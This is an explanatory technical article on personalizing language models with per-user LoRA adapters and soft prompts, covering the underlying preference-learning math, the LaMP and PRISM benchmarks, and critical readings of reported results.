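# Personalizing language models with per-user adapters and soft prompts, compared with controllable generation

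## Background: user data, small trainable modules and preference rewards

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and nearly everyone who uses a given model gets the same one. Personalization means fitting its answers to a particular person. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to changes that serve one user or one group, which excludes training that improves a model at a task for everyone. Engineers use two main approaches. They can train a small set of numbers for each user and add it to the shared model (the base model), whose own weights stay fixed. Or they can keep one model for all users and steer it while it writes, which is called controllable generation.

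The goal has a compact statement. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write r(x, y, u) for the reward, a number that measures how well the answer y to the input x satisfies the user u. Personalization then asks, for every user u, for a model πᵤ with

πᵤ = the model π that maximizes the average of r(x, y, u),

where the average runs over the inputs x and over the answers y that π writes for them.

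Suppose a user, Nora, likes short, plain summaries and pastes in a ten-page report on a city's water supply. A good general model may return a careful, correct 400-word summary under five headings, but Nora would rate it below four sentences in everyday language. An engineer at the water company might prefer the longer summary. Zhang and colleagues picture this as nested sets, in which the good answers are a subset of everything a model could write, and the answers that suit one user are a subset of the good ones. Two users' sets may not overlap at all. A system can't look up Nora's reward r, so it has to infer it from her data.

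### What a system can know about a user

Nora's own writing is often the easiest data to get. Her old summaries, emails and posts show her vocabulary and sentence length, and a model can train on them directly or read a few before it answers, without needing ratings. Zhang and colleagues note that such text is noisy and uneven in quality. It also records how a person writes, and people do not always want to read what they would have written.

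A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the user preferred. Pairs provide more direct evidence about r than any other data, and they can reveal preferences that a user never states. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call these implicit preferences, in contrast to the explicit ones in a user's own description. Xie and colleagues observe that one person's feedback is often too sparse to learn from, which is why many methods also use data from other users with similar tastes.

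The third kind of user data is stated wishes, such as "keep it short, no jargon". They work from the first minute and need no training, but it is less clear how far to trust them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people how much they valued properties such as factuality or creativity, and later asked the same people why they had picked one model's answer over the others. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though Kirk and colleagues note that the task design or the conversations may explain part of the gap.

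When no better user data exists, personalization methods sometimes use fixed attributes such as age and occupation. These are easy to collect, but they do not reflect changes in a person's tastes.

### Tokens and small trainable modules

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, given the input and everything written so far; the system chooses one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is a product:

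P(answer | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

Training on a person's texts adjusts weights so that the tokens that person wrote become more probable. A model trained on Nora's texts should be more likely to continue "The report finds that" with "costs rose" than with "expenditure exhibited an upward trend".

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so personalizing a model this way requires storing a full copy for each user. That is impractical for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which has 175 billion weights that take up 350 GB. Researchers first faced this problem when fine-tuning models for many tasks, and the small modules now used for personalization began as a way to avoid storing a full copy for each task.

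**Bottleneck adapters.** In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues built on a 2017 idea by inserting small new layers into a Transformer, the layered design behind today's language models. Each layer of a Transformer passes on a list of d numbers for every token. The adapter shrinks that list to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers, and adds it to the original list. It has 2md + d + m trainable numbers, which is small when m is much smaller than d. Its weights start near zero, so at first the network behaves as if the adapter were absent. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, BERT with adapters scored 80.0 on average, against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many numbers per task. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library, uses "adapter" more broadly, for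 any method that trains few parameters and keeps them in a separable module.

**LoRA (2021).** Low-rank adaptation adds no layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, as it is and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. An input x then produces

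h = Wx + BAx,

so the layer behaves as though its weights were W + BA. (In practice a constant scales the correction.) For a square matrix with d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero and A at random values, so training sets out from the unchanged base model.

The method assumes that adapting a model requires only a low-rank change to its weights. This held for GPT-3, where a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. Adapting two matrices in each layer with a rank of four reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. At that size, a hundred versions plus the base model need about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

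LoRA can also run faster than bottleneck adapters. An operator can compute W + BA once, store the sum, and run the model at its usual speed. Bottleneck adapters add steps that the hardware must carry out one after another; Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21% to 30% on GPT-2 medium with one short input at a time. But a merged matrix serves only one version of the model. If Nora and a stranger send requests at the same moment, the operator must either keep their corrections unmerged or process the two requests separately. This is a nuisance for a company with many tasks, and it happens routinely when each person has a separate LoRA.

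**Soft prompts (2021).** A language model represents each input token as a vector of e numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) adds p vectors before the input and trains only those p × e numbers. The vectors act like words at the start of a prompt but match no real words, and Lester and colleagues could not interpret what they learned, apart from traces of the words used to initialize them. For T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, five vectors contain 20,480 numbers. At that size, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, but they did worse than fine-tuning on smaller models. Because the base model never changes, requests with different soft prompts can run in the same batch. A related technique, prefix tuning, adds learned vectors at every layer. Hu and colleagues object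 that such methods leave less room for the input, and they found prefix tuning hard to optimize.

Any of these modules becomes personal when it is trained on one user's data. Nora's module could be a LoRA or ten vectors placed before her prompts, either of them trained on her history.

### From preferences to rewards

Next-token training suits texts. A preference pair needs something else, because the preferred answer may be only the better of two poor ones, and the pair contains information about both. The usual tool is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To connect that number with people's choices, researchers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

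P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the pairs, where y₁ is the preferred answer, and so raises the rewards of the answers people chose relative to those they rejected.

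The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own, and Nora's 3.2 can't be meaningfully compared with someone else's. A tester can still check the order of the rewards. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the user's preferred answer first, and chance level is 50%. Individual taste is hard to rank. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of the existing reward models, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three subject areas.

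The classic way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fits the reward, then trains the language model to earn more of it, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the middle stage. Their method, DPO, begins from a known result, namely that the best possible model under the RLHF objective is

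π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give, which is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers respond to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities from two language models:

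loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] ).

Suppose Nora chose the four-sentence summary over the 400-word one. Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the short text relative to the long one, with π₀ as the reference point. It changes the weights most for pairs the model still orders wrongly. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or have to generate text during training.

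Neither loss contains the user u, though. Li and colleagues proved that a reward fitted to pooled data without regard to who made each choice reproduces the overall vote shares. If seven people in ten prefer the long summary, its fitted probability is 70% for everyone, including Nora, and the larger the majority, the further this estimate is from the minority's preference. A personal reward includes u, so it scores an answer for one user. A system can add this reward to the base model's probabilities as it chooses each token, which is called reward-guided decoding.

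### LaMP and PRISM

Much of the evidence on how well personalization works comes from two datasets. One is LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether a model can reproduce what a real person wrote, tagged or rated. Each of its seven tasks pairs an input with the user's past items and a correct output.

| Task | What the model must produce | Source | Score |
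|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-1 | Which of two papers an author cites | Citation Network Dataset | Accuracy |
| LaMP-2 | One of 15 tags for a movie | MovieLens | Accuracy, F1 |
| LaMP-3 | One to five stars for a review | Amazon reviews | MAE, RMSE |
| LaMP-4 | A journalist's headline | Huffington Post | ROUGE |
| LaMP-5 | A researcher's paper title | Citation Network Dataset | ROUGE |
| LaMP-6 | An email subject line | Avocado emails (private) | ROUGE |
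| LaMP-7 | A tweet in the user's style | Sentiment140 | ROUGE |

F1 accounts for both missed and wrong tags. MAE is the average error in stars, and RMSE weights large errors more heavily. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated text shares with the one the person wrote, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share.

Salemi and colleagues tried retrieval prompting, which places relevant items from the user's history in the prompt and trains nothing for that user. With a shared 250-million-parameter model fine-tuned for each task, accuracy on citations for new users rose from 51.8% to 73.4%. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.153 to 0.186 for headlines, but only from 0.509 to 0.528 for tweets. Larger models without fine-tuning did slightly worse on tweets when given the user's history. Scores on the writing tasks therefore differ little between a method that works and one that does not,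 so small differences in ROUGE are weak evidence that one method is better.

A more serious problem with the score, which Salemi and colleagues acknowledge, is that ROUGE doesn't take the user's opinion into account. Nora might be delighted with a summary that shares few words with hers. The texts are also short, and since most of them were already public, a model's original training may have included them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) therefore adds LaMP-QA, a newer benchmark that evaluates long answers using criteria drawn from each user's own account of what they need.

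LaMP is still used regularly, but results from different papers are seldom directly comparable. The benchmark's makers replaced an early news-classification task with movie tagging, and some researchers still report both. The organizers withhold the test answers, so *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports scores on the validation data. The choice of users also matters. Users in the citation task have about 91 past items on average, according to *Matryoshka Pilot* (2024). *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tests on the 100 most active users, who have about 318.

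Unlike LaMP, which contains users' writing, PRISM contains their ratings of model answers. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey, described in their own words how an AI should behave, and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated up to four answers to each opening message on a slider with a hidden scale from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. Any two answers to the same message with different ratings form a preference pair.

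Unlike LaMP, PRISM contains people's ratings of machine-written text. It also covers disagreement on purpose, since the instructions steered many of the conversations toward values and controversial subjects. The participants all spoke English, and the sample leans toward white, Western and educated people. To keep length from influencing the ratings, Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words. This matters for Nora, because a preference for short answers can hardly show up in the data. In an unusual follow-up two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the participants again to judge models trained on the earlier ratings.

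### Three kinds of newcomer

An unseen user is a person whose data was not used to train the shared components. Researchers use the term for three quite different situations.

A user who is new to the base model may still have a history on which to train a personal module. In One PEFT Per User, Tan and colleagues kept their 100 test users out of the base model's training and then trained a separate LoRA on each user's history.

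Other new users have a history, but nothing is trained for them individually. LaMP includes a data split for this case where no user appears in both the training and test sets, and a new user's items appear only in the prompt. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can also turn such a user's history into an adapter in one pass.

Some new users have no history at all. Li and colleagues train a generic set of vectors alongside the personal ones and use it for anyone the system does not recognize. This set captures what users have in common, so on her first day Nora would get a summary suited to users in general, unless she says what she wants.

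A method can work well for the first group and not help the last at all, so the claim that it "works for new users" is incomplete without specifying which new users were tested.

### Parameters for each user, or one model steered as it writes

Salemi and colleagues considered training a model for each user but decided against it, because a service with millions or billions of users would have to store and run all those versions. Tan and colleagues chose per-user training because people can own their modules, and because a trained module can pick up patterns that retrieval misses when no past item resembles the new request. Small modules take less storage than full models, but the total still grows with every user, and each module needs enough history to train on.

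With steering, the operator keeps one model and supplies the user's preference during generation, either as attributes (named properties of text, such as length or formality, that can be turned up or down) or as a personal reward. A new user needs no new weights in the language model, but someone must already have named the right attribute or learned a reward that ranks answers as the user would. Xie and colleagues also point out that calculating rewards during generation adds considerable computation.

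Nora's preference for short summaries is easy to specify and control, but her preference for plain ones is harder. "Plain" might mean common words, fewer subordinate clauses, no headings, or some mixture she couldn't describe. A LoRA trained on her summaries might learn that mixture without anyone defining it, if she has written enough of them. A preference reward might learn it too, but only from pairs that differ in plainness.

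## Training a separate adapter for each user

The most direct way to give Nora a model of her own is to fit a LoRA only to her history. Tan and colleagues named this method One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA and soft prompts.

### Two rounds of training

In the first round, the developer trains the base model on a task, such as tagging movies, using other people's data. Tan and colleagues used a shared LoRA about 0.5% the size of the model and merged it into the model's weights. After this round, the model answers with one of the 15 possible movie tags, so training on a user's own, much smaller history only has to add that user's habits.

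In the second round, the developer freezes the adapted model and adds a new LoRA for one user. Each matrix that receives one becomes

Wᵤ = W₀ + BA + BᵤAᵤ,

where W₀ is the original matrix, BA is the shared correction for the task, and BᵤAᵤ belongs to the user u. Only Bᵤ and Aᵤ change in this round. Write θᵤ for all of the user's matrices together, and suppose the history contains n pairs of an input xᵢ and the output yᵢ that the user gave. Training then minimizes

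loss(θᵤ) = −[log P(y₁ | x₁, θᵤ) + log P(y₂ | x₂, θᵤ) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ, θᵤ)].

Each term adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in one output. This loss trains the adapter only to imitate the user's writing, so if Nora writes long summaries but likes to read short ones, her adapter will produce long ones.

After training, the operator stores θᵤ and loads it beside the base model whenever Nora sends a request.

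OPPU comes in three versions, which differ only in the input. The first uses the request alone. The second adds a few relevant items from the user's history, both in training and in use. The third also adds a short profile of the user, which a language model writes from the same history. When the system prepares an item from the history for training, it may retrieve only earlier items, because only earlier items are available when a user makes a real request.

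Many users' histories don't match the task's format. In LaMP's tweet task, the model must rewrite a neutral sentence in the user's style, but the history contains only the user's tweets, without neutral versions. For such histories, Tan and colleagues train the adapter to predict each next token of the user's texts alone. Nora would be in this position if she had kept her summaries but not the reports. Her adapter could still learn her vocabulary and sentence length, but the summaries alone would give no evidence of what she leaves out.

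To measure the effect of incomplete records, Tan and colleagues deleted half of every item. In movie tagging, an adapter trained on full records reached 60.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49.9% with the tags alone and 48.6% with the movie descriptions alone, hardly better than the 47.8% of the model without personalization. The adapter evidently has to be trained on descriptions paired with their tags. The loss was smaller for paper titles, where ROUGE-1 fell from 0.519 to 0.497 with only abstracts and 0.489 with only titles. When one retrieved item was added to the prompt, movie-tagging accuracy was about the same with half records (62.4% or 63.4%) as with full ones (62.6%).

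### Four million numbers per user

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 32 layers. They gave each user a LoRA of rank 8 on two matrices in every layer, the query and value projections. These belong to attention, the part of a layer that passes information between tokens, and each has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A rank-8 LoRA holds 65,536 numbers for one such matrix, which gives:

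- one layer: 2 × 65,536 = 131,072 numbers
- the whole model: 32 × 131,072 = 4,194,304

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure, 4.19 million numbers per user, for the OPPU configuration it compares with its own method, which trains only eight. At two bytes per number, one user's OPPU adapter takes up about 8.4 MB.

LoRA's four million trained numbers are about 0.06% of the model's seven billion. Tan and colleagues instead list LoRA at 0.01% and (IA)³, a module that only rescales some of the numbers inside each layer, at 0.06%. The two percentages look swapped, since (IA)³ in its usual form would train about 614,000 numbers in this model, or roughly 0.01%.

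OPPU adapters are not always this size. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses OPPU with 167,772,160 numbers per user, exactly 40 times as many. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an adapter gets that large by using rank 64 and adapting all seven large matrices in every layer. A developer who reads that "OPPU with rank 8" worked well therefore also needs to know which matrices had a LoRA.

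### Results against no personalization and against retrieval

Tan and colleagues tested per-user adapters on seven LaMP tasks, using the 100 most active users in each. The adapter alone raised movie-tagging accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. In the product-rating task, the average error fell from 0.223 to 0.179 stars.

The evidence for the movie-tagging gain is much stronger than the evidence for the rating gain. The movie test has 3,302 requests, and the improved model tagged about 400 more movies the way the user had. The rating test has only 112 reviews, so the drop in average error from 0.223 to 0.179 stars is a drop from 25 to 20 stars in total. A handful of reviews could account for that difference. The tests for citations, paper titles and tweets are about as small, with 107 to 123 requests each.

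Retrieval prompting is a harder baseline to beat than no personalization. Tan and colleagues made it a strong one by fine-tuning a shared model to use the retrieved items.

| Task and score | Retrieval prompting | Adapter alone | Adapter and one retrieved item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 58.7% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Movie tags, F1 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.531 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
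| Paper titles, ROUGE-L | 0.445 | 0.442 | 0.457 |

Retrieval thus achieved most of the adapter's 12-point gain in movie tagging and did slightly better than the adapter on two of these four scores. It did clearly better in other tasks. It put 83.2% of news articles in the right category, against 81.0% for the adapter alone, or about 130 more of the 6,033 articles. For tweets, ROUGE-1 was 0.568 with retrieval and 0.539 with the adapter.

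The tweet result is easy to understand, since the adapter was not trained on any examples of the rewriting it had to do. In the news task, a journalist's earlier article on the same subject is labeled with its category, so a model given that article in its prompt needs to have learned almost nothing about the journalist.

Combining an adapter with retrieval usually worked best. Retrieved items supply details relevant to the current request, while the adapter stores habits from the user's whole history. But the two overlap. As Tan and colleagues put more retrieved items in the prompt, scores rose with and without the adapter, and the gap between them narrowed. An operator who can use long prompts can therefore expect a smaller gain from adding an adapter.

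### When nothing in the history resembles the request

If Nora has summarized only reports on water and now pastes in one on school meals, the closest match retrieved from her history may mislead the model. Tan and colleagues simulated this by removing from each user's history the items that resembled the request. Retrieval prompting then often did no better than the unpersonalized model. The adapters kept their advantage, on their own in the classification tasks and together with a retrieved item in the writing tasks.

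One user in the movie data often chose the tag "based on a book." When retrieval found no close match for a new movie, the model chose the wrong tag, but with the adapter it chose the right one. An adapter trained on the full history can learn how often a person uses each tag, which helps with any movie. A sentence in the prompt could also convey some of this, and the profiles that Tan and colleagues used for movie tagging do name the user's most common tag.

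This experiment is the best evidence for training an adapter at all, since it tests the case in which the method that takes less compute should fail. Tan and colleagues report that adapters trained on the reduced histories even outperformed models trained on all of a user's items, which is puzzling because the removed items should have been the most useful. The result may be noise, or it may come from conflicts within long histories. OPPU trains on everything a person has done, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interests change and can contradict one another.

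### Choosing the module and its rank

OPPU also works with modules other than LoRA. Tan and colleagues compared LoRA, (IA)³ and a soft prompt on movie tags and paper titles, and all three improved the results. LoRA usually scored highest, followed by (IA)³ and then the soft prompt, which had about 0.001% as many parameters as the model. The ranking follows the size of the modules, so LoRA's lead could come from its form, from having more parameters to train, or both.

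The rank of a LoRA limits how many independent changes it can make to a layer's output. With a rank of one, Bᵤ is a single column b and Aᵤ a single row a, and the correction to an input x is

BᵤAᵤx = b × (a · x).

Whatever the input, the output moves along the same direction b, and only the distance varies. A rank of eight allows eight such directions.

*PLUME* reports that OPPU's scores on writing tasks drop sharply when the rank is low. *Aplaud* gives detailed numbers for a different task, predicting a person's answers to some survey questions from their answers to others. It uses a Pew Research Center survey on trust in science, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for every possible answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

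| Rank of the user's LoRA | Size relative to the model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal LoRA | 0 | 72.1% | 0.453 |
| 1 | 0.033% | 73.1% | 0.528 |
| 2 | 0.066% | 74.1% | 0.532 |
| 4 | 0.13% | 75.5% | 0.536 |
| 8 | 0.27% | 75.8% | 0.597 |
| 16 | 0.53% | 76.1% | 0.662 |
| 32 | 1.06% | 76.9% | 0.691 |
| 64 | 2.12% | 77.0% | 0.693 |
| 128 | 4.24% | 77.0% | 0.683 |

Accuracy changes little between rank 64 and rank 1, but macro-F1 drops by 0.165. A small adapter still predicts the common answers but misses the rare ones, where a person differs from the majority. Someone who looked only at accuracy might choose rank 4 and lose much of the personalization. The adapters in the original OPPU test are close in size to the rank 2 adapters in this table.

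Rank 8 can be enough in some settings. In another experiment on the same survey, OPPU reached a macro-F1 of 0.700 at LoRA rank 8. The training schedule may also explain part of the drop. Li, Jin and colleagues trained every model for five epochs (passes through the data), and a smaller LoRA may need a higher learning rate or more training to change the model as much as a larger one. A developer would need to retune the learning rate and number of epochs before concluding that a small adapter lacks capacity.

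### Overfitting and short histories

A model overfits when it learns coincidental details of its training examples along with the general pattern. If three of Nora's ten summaries begin with a date, her adapter may open every summary with one. As the adapter overfits, its loss on her history keeps falling while its results on new reports get worse.

OPPU's drop at low rank is evidence of underfitting, although *PLUME* mentions it in the same passage that presents overfitting as a main weakness of OPPU. If the module were overfitting, lowering its rank should have improved its results, but they got worse. Overfitting from excess capacity would appear at high rank, where doubling the rank from 64 to 128 leaves accuracy unchanged and lowers macro-F1 by 0.010, a difference too small to prove much.

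Clearer signs come from the smaller personal modules that both papers propose, which reuse parts of a shared LoRA. When Li, Zhou and colleagues enlarged the personal part of their module, scores for writing paper abstracts peaked at rank 4 and then declined. In *Aplaud*, training for ten epochs instead of five lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 76.9% on a survey about trust in science and from 65.4% to 64.3% on one about family life. It raised accuracy by almost a point on a survey about gender and leadership, so no single number of epochs suits every dataset.

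The amount of history mattered more than either setting. Li, Jin and colleagues trained their module on smaller and smaller shares of each person's answers and compared it with the shared LoRA, which is the same for everyone.

| Share of the person's training data | Gender and leadership, accuracy | Trust in science, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared LoRA, no personal module | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
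| 50% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% |

The personal module gave no benefit with a fifth of the data and made results worse with a tenth. People in these surveys had only about 20 to 40 answers each, so a tenth is two to four. This module is far smaller than OPPU's rank-64 LoRA, and a full LoRA might overfit such a short history more severely. Even with all the data, a personal adapter does not always help. On the General Social Survey, OPPU on Llama-2-7B was slightly less accurate than the shared LoRA, at 37.0% against 37.9%.

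Tan and colleagues used cautious training settings in the original OPPU paper. They trained for three epochs on classification and rating tasks and two on writing tasks, with a low learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty on large weights that was ten times as strong for writing. With their batch sizes, an average user's adapter received about 30 updates in the tweet task, 42 in movie tagging and 960 in product rating. Thirty small updates leave a LoRA close to its starting point, which may have contributed to the weak tweet result. This can't fully explain the result, however, because movie tagging improved greatly with only slightly more updates.

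Training time grew in proportion to the number of past items each user had. Tan and colleagues took between 12 minutes and 12 hours to train 100 adapters one after another on a server with three GPUs, or about seven seconds to seven minutes per user.

The loss on the history used to train an adapter can't reveal overfitting, so a developer needs to test the adapter on items left out of training. For Nora, the developer could train on her older summaries, test on the most recent ones, and use the adapter only if it beats the shared model on that test. Testing leaves less data for training, and with ten summaries the test would be nearly worthless. For users with so little history, it is safer to start with retrieval and train an adapter later.

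### What the most active users can show

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on the 100 most active users for each task. These users had an average of 56 past items in movie tagging, 121 in the tweet task, 443 in the title task and 960 in product rating. This selection probably favors the adapter over retrieval. Long histories help retrieval too, because they make a close match more likely, but a prompt includes only one to four retrieved items, while the adapter trains on the whole history.

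Tan and colleagues also tested OPPU on less active users, drawing 20 at random from each of several activity levels for tasks involving movie tags and tweets. Adapters combined with retrieval did best at every level, and their lead grew with the length of the history. This supports using OPPU for people with moderate histories, but 20 users per level is too few to show at what history length the benefit ends.

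Later work has largely kept this way of selecting users. Li, Jin and colleagues chose the 200 people with the highest response rates in each survey, Li, Zhou and colleagues chose 200 users with sufficient histories, and Sui and colleagues followed OPPU's choice of users. Agreement among these papers is therefore weak evidence about a typical person, who may have written only five reviews.

Testing only on heavy users also makes it harder to tell what an adapter has learned, because the first round of training uses data from less active people. If prolific reviewers rate products differently from occasional ones, each test user's adapter can improve results by learning what prolific reviewers have in common, which will look like personalization. Tan and colleagues found that different users' adapters resembled one another, with cosine similarities (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means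 unrelated) of mostly 0.4 to 0.7. Some of this similarity may arise because LoRAs that start from the same random values stay similar after brief training. Giving each test user another heavy user's adapter would test directly for a group effect. Any gain that remained would come from what heavy users share, and a shared module could provide it without a separate LoRA for each person.

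## Learning a soft prompt for each user

A soft prompt can serve the same purpose as a per-user adapter at about a hundredth of its size. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) proposed one prefix for each user, so that an operator could add or delete users individually. Researchers have since built personal soft prompts in two ways. The first directly trains a separate set of vectors for each known user. The second uses a shared network, called an encoder, that takes a user's history and outputs the vectors. The first design would store Nora's vectors as a row in a table, while the second would need only her history to produce them.

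### Vectors trained from a user's choices

The first design includes Personalized RLHF (P-RLHF), which Li and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. OPPU imitates a user's writing, but P-RLHF trains on preference pairs, so it can learn what Nora likes to read even if she writes differently. The soft prompt of user i is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ,

where e₀ is the same for everyone and oᵢ is the user's own offset. If nearly all users want accurate answers and Nora also wants short ones, e₀ can represent the first preference and her offset the second. The system places eᵢ before her request. If she has described herself or her wishes in words, that text goes into the prompt too, as ordinary tokens.

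The training loss, called P-DPO, extends the DPO loss. For a pair in which user u preferred y₁ to y₂, let

m(u) = β log[π(y₁ | x, u)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x, u)/π₀(y₂ | x)].

This is the difference between the implied rewards of the two answers when the user's soft prompt is in place. Write m(0) for the same difference with only e₀ in place. Then

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(0)).

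The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. Each of Nora's choices counts twice, once as evidence about her and once as evidence about users in general. The second term makes e₀ useful on its own. When Li and colleagues removed it by setting α to 1, accuracy for known users rose from 91.0% to 93.5%, but accuracy for new users fluctuated widely during training.

In a model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of ten vectors contains 40,960 numbers. That is about 1% of the 4.19 million in an OPPU adapter, and takes up 82 KB per user instead of 8.4 MB.

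A second version of P-RLHF needs even less. It builds every user's soft prompt from K shared ones, called cluster vectors. With K = 10,

eᵢ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀,

where each v is a complete soft prompt of 40,960 numbers and only the ten weights w belong to the user. Separate offsets for the 1,500 people in PRISM would take 61 million numbers. Ten clusters take 409,600 shared numbers and 15,000 weights. In return, every user's soft prompt has to be a mixture of the same ten, which may leave no room for an unusual taste.

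Along with these vectors, Li and colleagues train a LoRA of rank 8, which all users share and which lets the language model adapt to the vectors it receives. The LoRA adds nothing to the storage per user, but a gain over the original model is then not due to the soft prompts alone. A model trained with ordinary DPO is a fairer comparison, since it has a shared LoRA too. None of their ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a method) freezes the language model, so they can't show how much the vectors would achieve without the LoRA.

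Other work shows that free vectors can carry information about a user into a frozen model. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a single vector for each of 30,287 Amazon reviewers and used it to predict their star ratings. The typical error (RMSE) was 0.94 stars, against 1.24 with random vectors. However, random vectors are a weak baseline because they carry no information and may also disturb the model. A small shared network also helped produce the ratings. The vectors work only with the language model they were trained on.

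### Simulated readers and six preference profiles

Li and colleagues first tested P-RLHF on users whose preferences they controlled. They took the ten workers who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They then trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on 23,299 of these comparisons.

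For the three workers who preferred short summaries, the trained model produced empty summaries. This is the correct solution to the problem as posed. If a user prefers the shorter text every time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires σ(r(short) − r(long)) = 1, which holds only if the difference in reward is infinite. The shortest possible answer, an empty one, then has the highest reward. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extrapolated.

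The result shows that the vectors can separate users with opposite tastes, but it also shows a danger of learning from pairs. Nora preferred a four-sentence summary to a 400-word one, but she would not prefer an empty summary to the four-sentence one. A model can learn where her preference for shorter summaries stops only if some of her pairs include a summary she found too short.

Li and colleagues also measured how often each model's implied reward ranked the preferred summary first.

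| Model | All ten workers | Prefer long | Prefer short | New workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, own offsets | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, own offsets, one vector instead of ten | 88.8% | 85.9% | 94.2% | 54.9% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, two clusters | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Ordinary DPO learned the majority's taste and was wrong about the minority's three times out of four. P-DPO worked for both groups, and one vector per user was nearly as good as ten. The weak result with two clusters is odd, since two cluster vectors should be enough to represent users with only two tastes. The cause is more likely training than capacity, so a developer should not set the number of clusters, K, to the number of tastes they expect.

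The second experiment used six preference profiles from Personalized Soups, a method that merges separately trained models. The profiles form three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. GPT-4 had labeled between 8,200 and 9,400 pairs of answers for each profile, and Li and colleagues treated each profile as one user. They had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 50 new instructions. Averaged over the six profiles, P-DPO won 89% of comparisons with the original model, Tulu-7B, and 91% with a version trained by ordinary DPO. It won 70% against Tulu-7B with the preference written in its prompt, but only 48% for the exhaustive-answer profile.

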